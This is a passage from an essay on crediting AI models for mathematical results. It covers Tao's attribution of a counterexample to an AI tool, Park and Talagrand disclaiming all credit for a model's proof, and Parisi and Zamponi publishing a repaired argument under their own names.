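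The model also does better on the four conditions here than Claude did in the jamming case. The map was new, since any earlier example would have disproved the conjecture. It was correct, and no physicist had to repair it. Anyone who knows what a counterexample is can recognize the map as one. The person who asked supplied the aim, but choosing a famous open problem is a smaller contribution than Parisi's. He had helped discover the identity and build the theory behind it before he asked for a proof.

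### How mathematicians gave the credit

Tao introduces the counterexample by writing that the conjecture "was recently shown (using the Fable AI)" to be false. He describes the model as a tool and doesn't name anyone who used it, so the sentence credits nobody with discovering the most famous part of the result. Tao was writing to explain the mathematics and perhaps gave the wording little thought.

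Two months later, Jinyoung Park and Michel Talagrand were more explicit about credit. Talagrand, who proved Parisi's formula for disordered magnets, had published a set of conjectures that he and Park call "daring", and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one of them. Park and Talagrand (2026) explain the argument, which they find "very beautiful", in *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1*. In a note beside the abstract, they attribute the proofs entirely to the model and state that "none of the authors claim any credit for them". They describe the paper as a service to other researchers and do not intend to publish it in a journal.

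Like Parisi, Talagrand had helped pose a question he could not answer, and he then explained an answer that came largely from a model. But Park and Talagrand gave up all credit for the proof, while Parisi and Zamponi published theirs in a journal under their own names.

Some of the difference is probably temperament, but the contributions differed too. Park and Talagrand had a finished proof to explain, while Parisi and Zamponi had a correct idea but a flawed argument, and had to find the flaw. If 36Kr is right about the flow equation, part of the mathematics was also Parisi's, and a note disclaiming all credit would have been false. Parisi and Zamponi could have written a narrower note crediting Claude with the test function and themselves with the repair.
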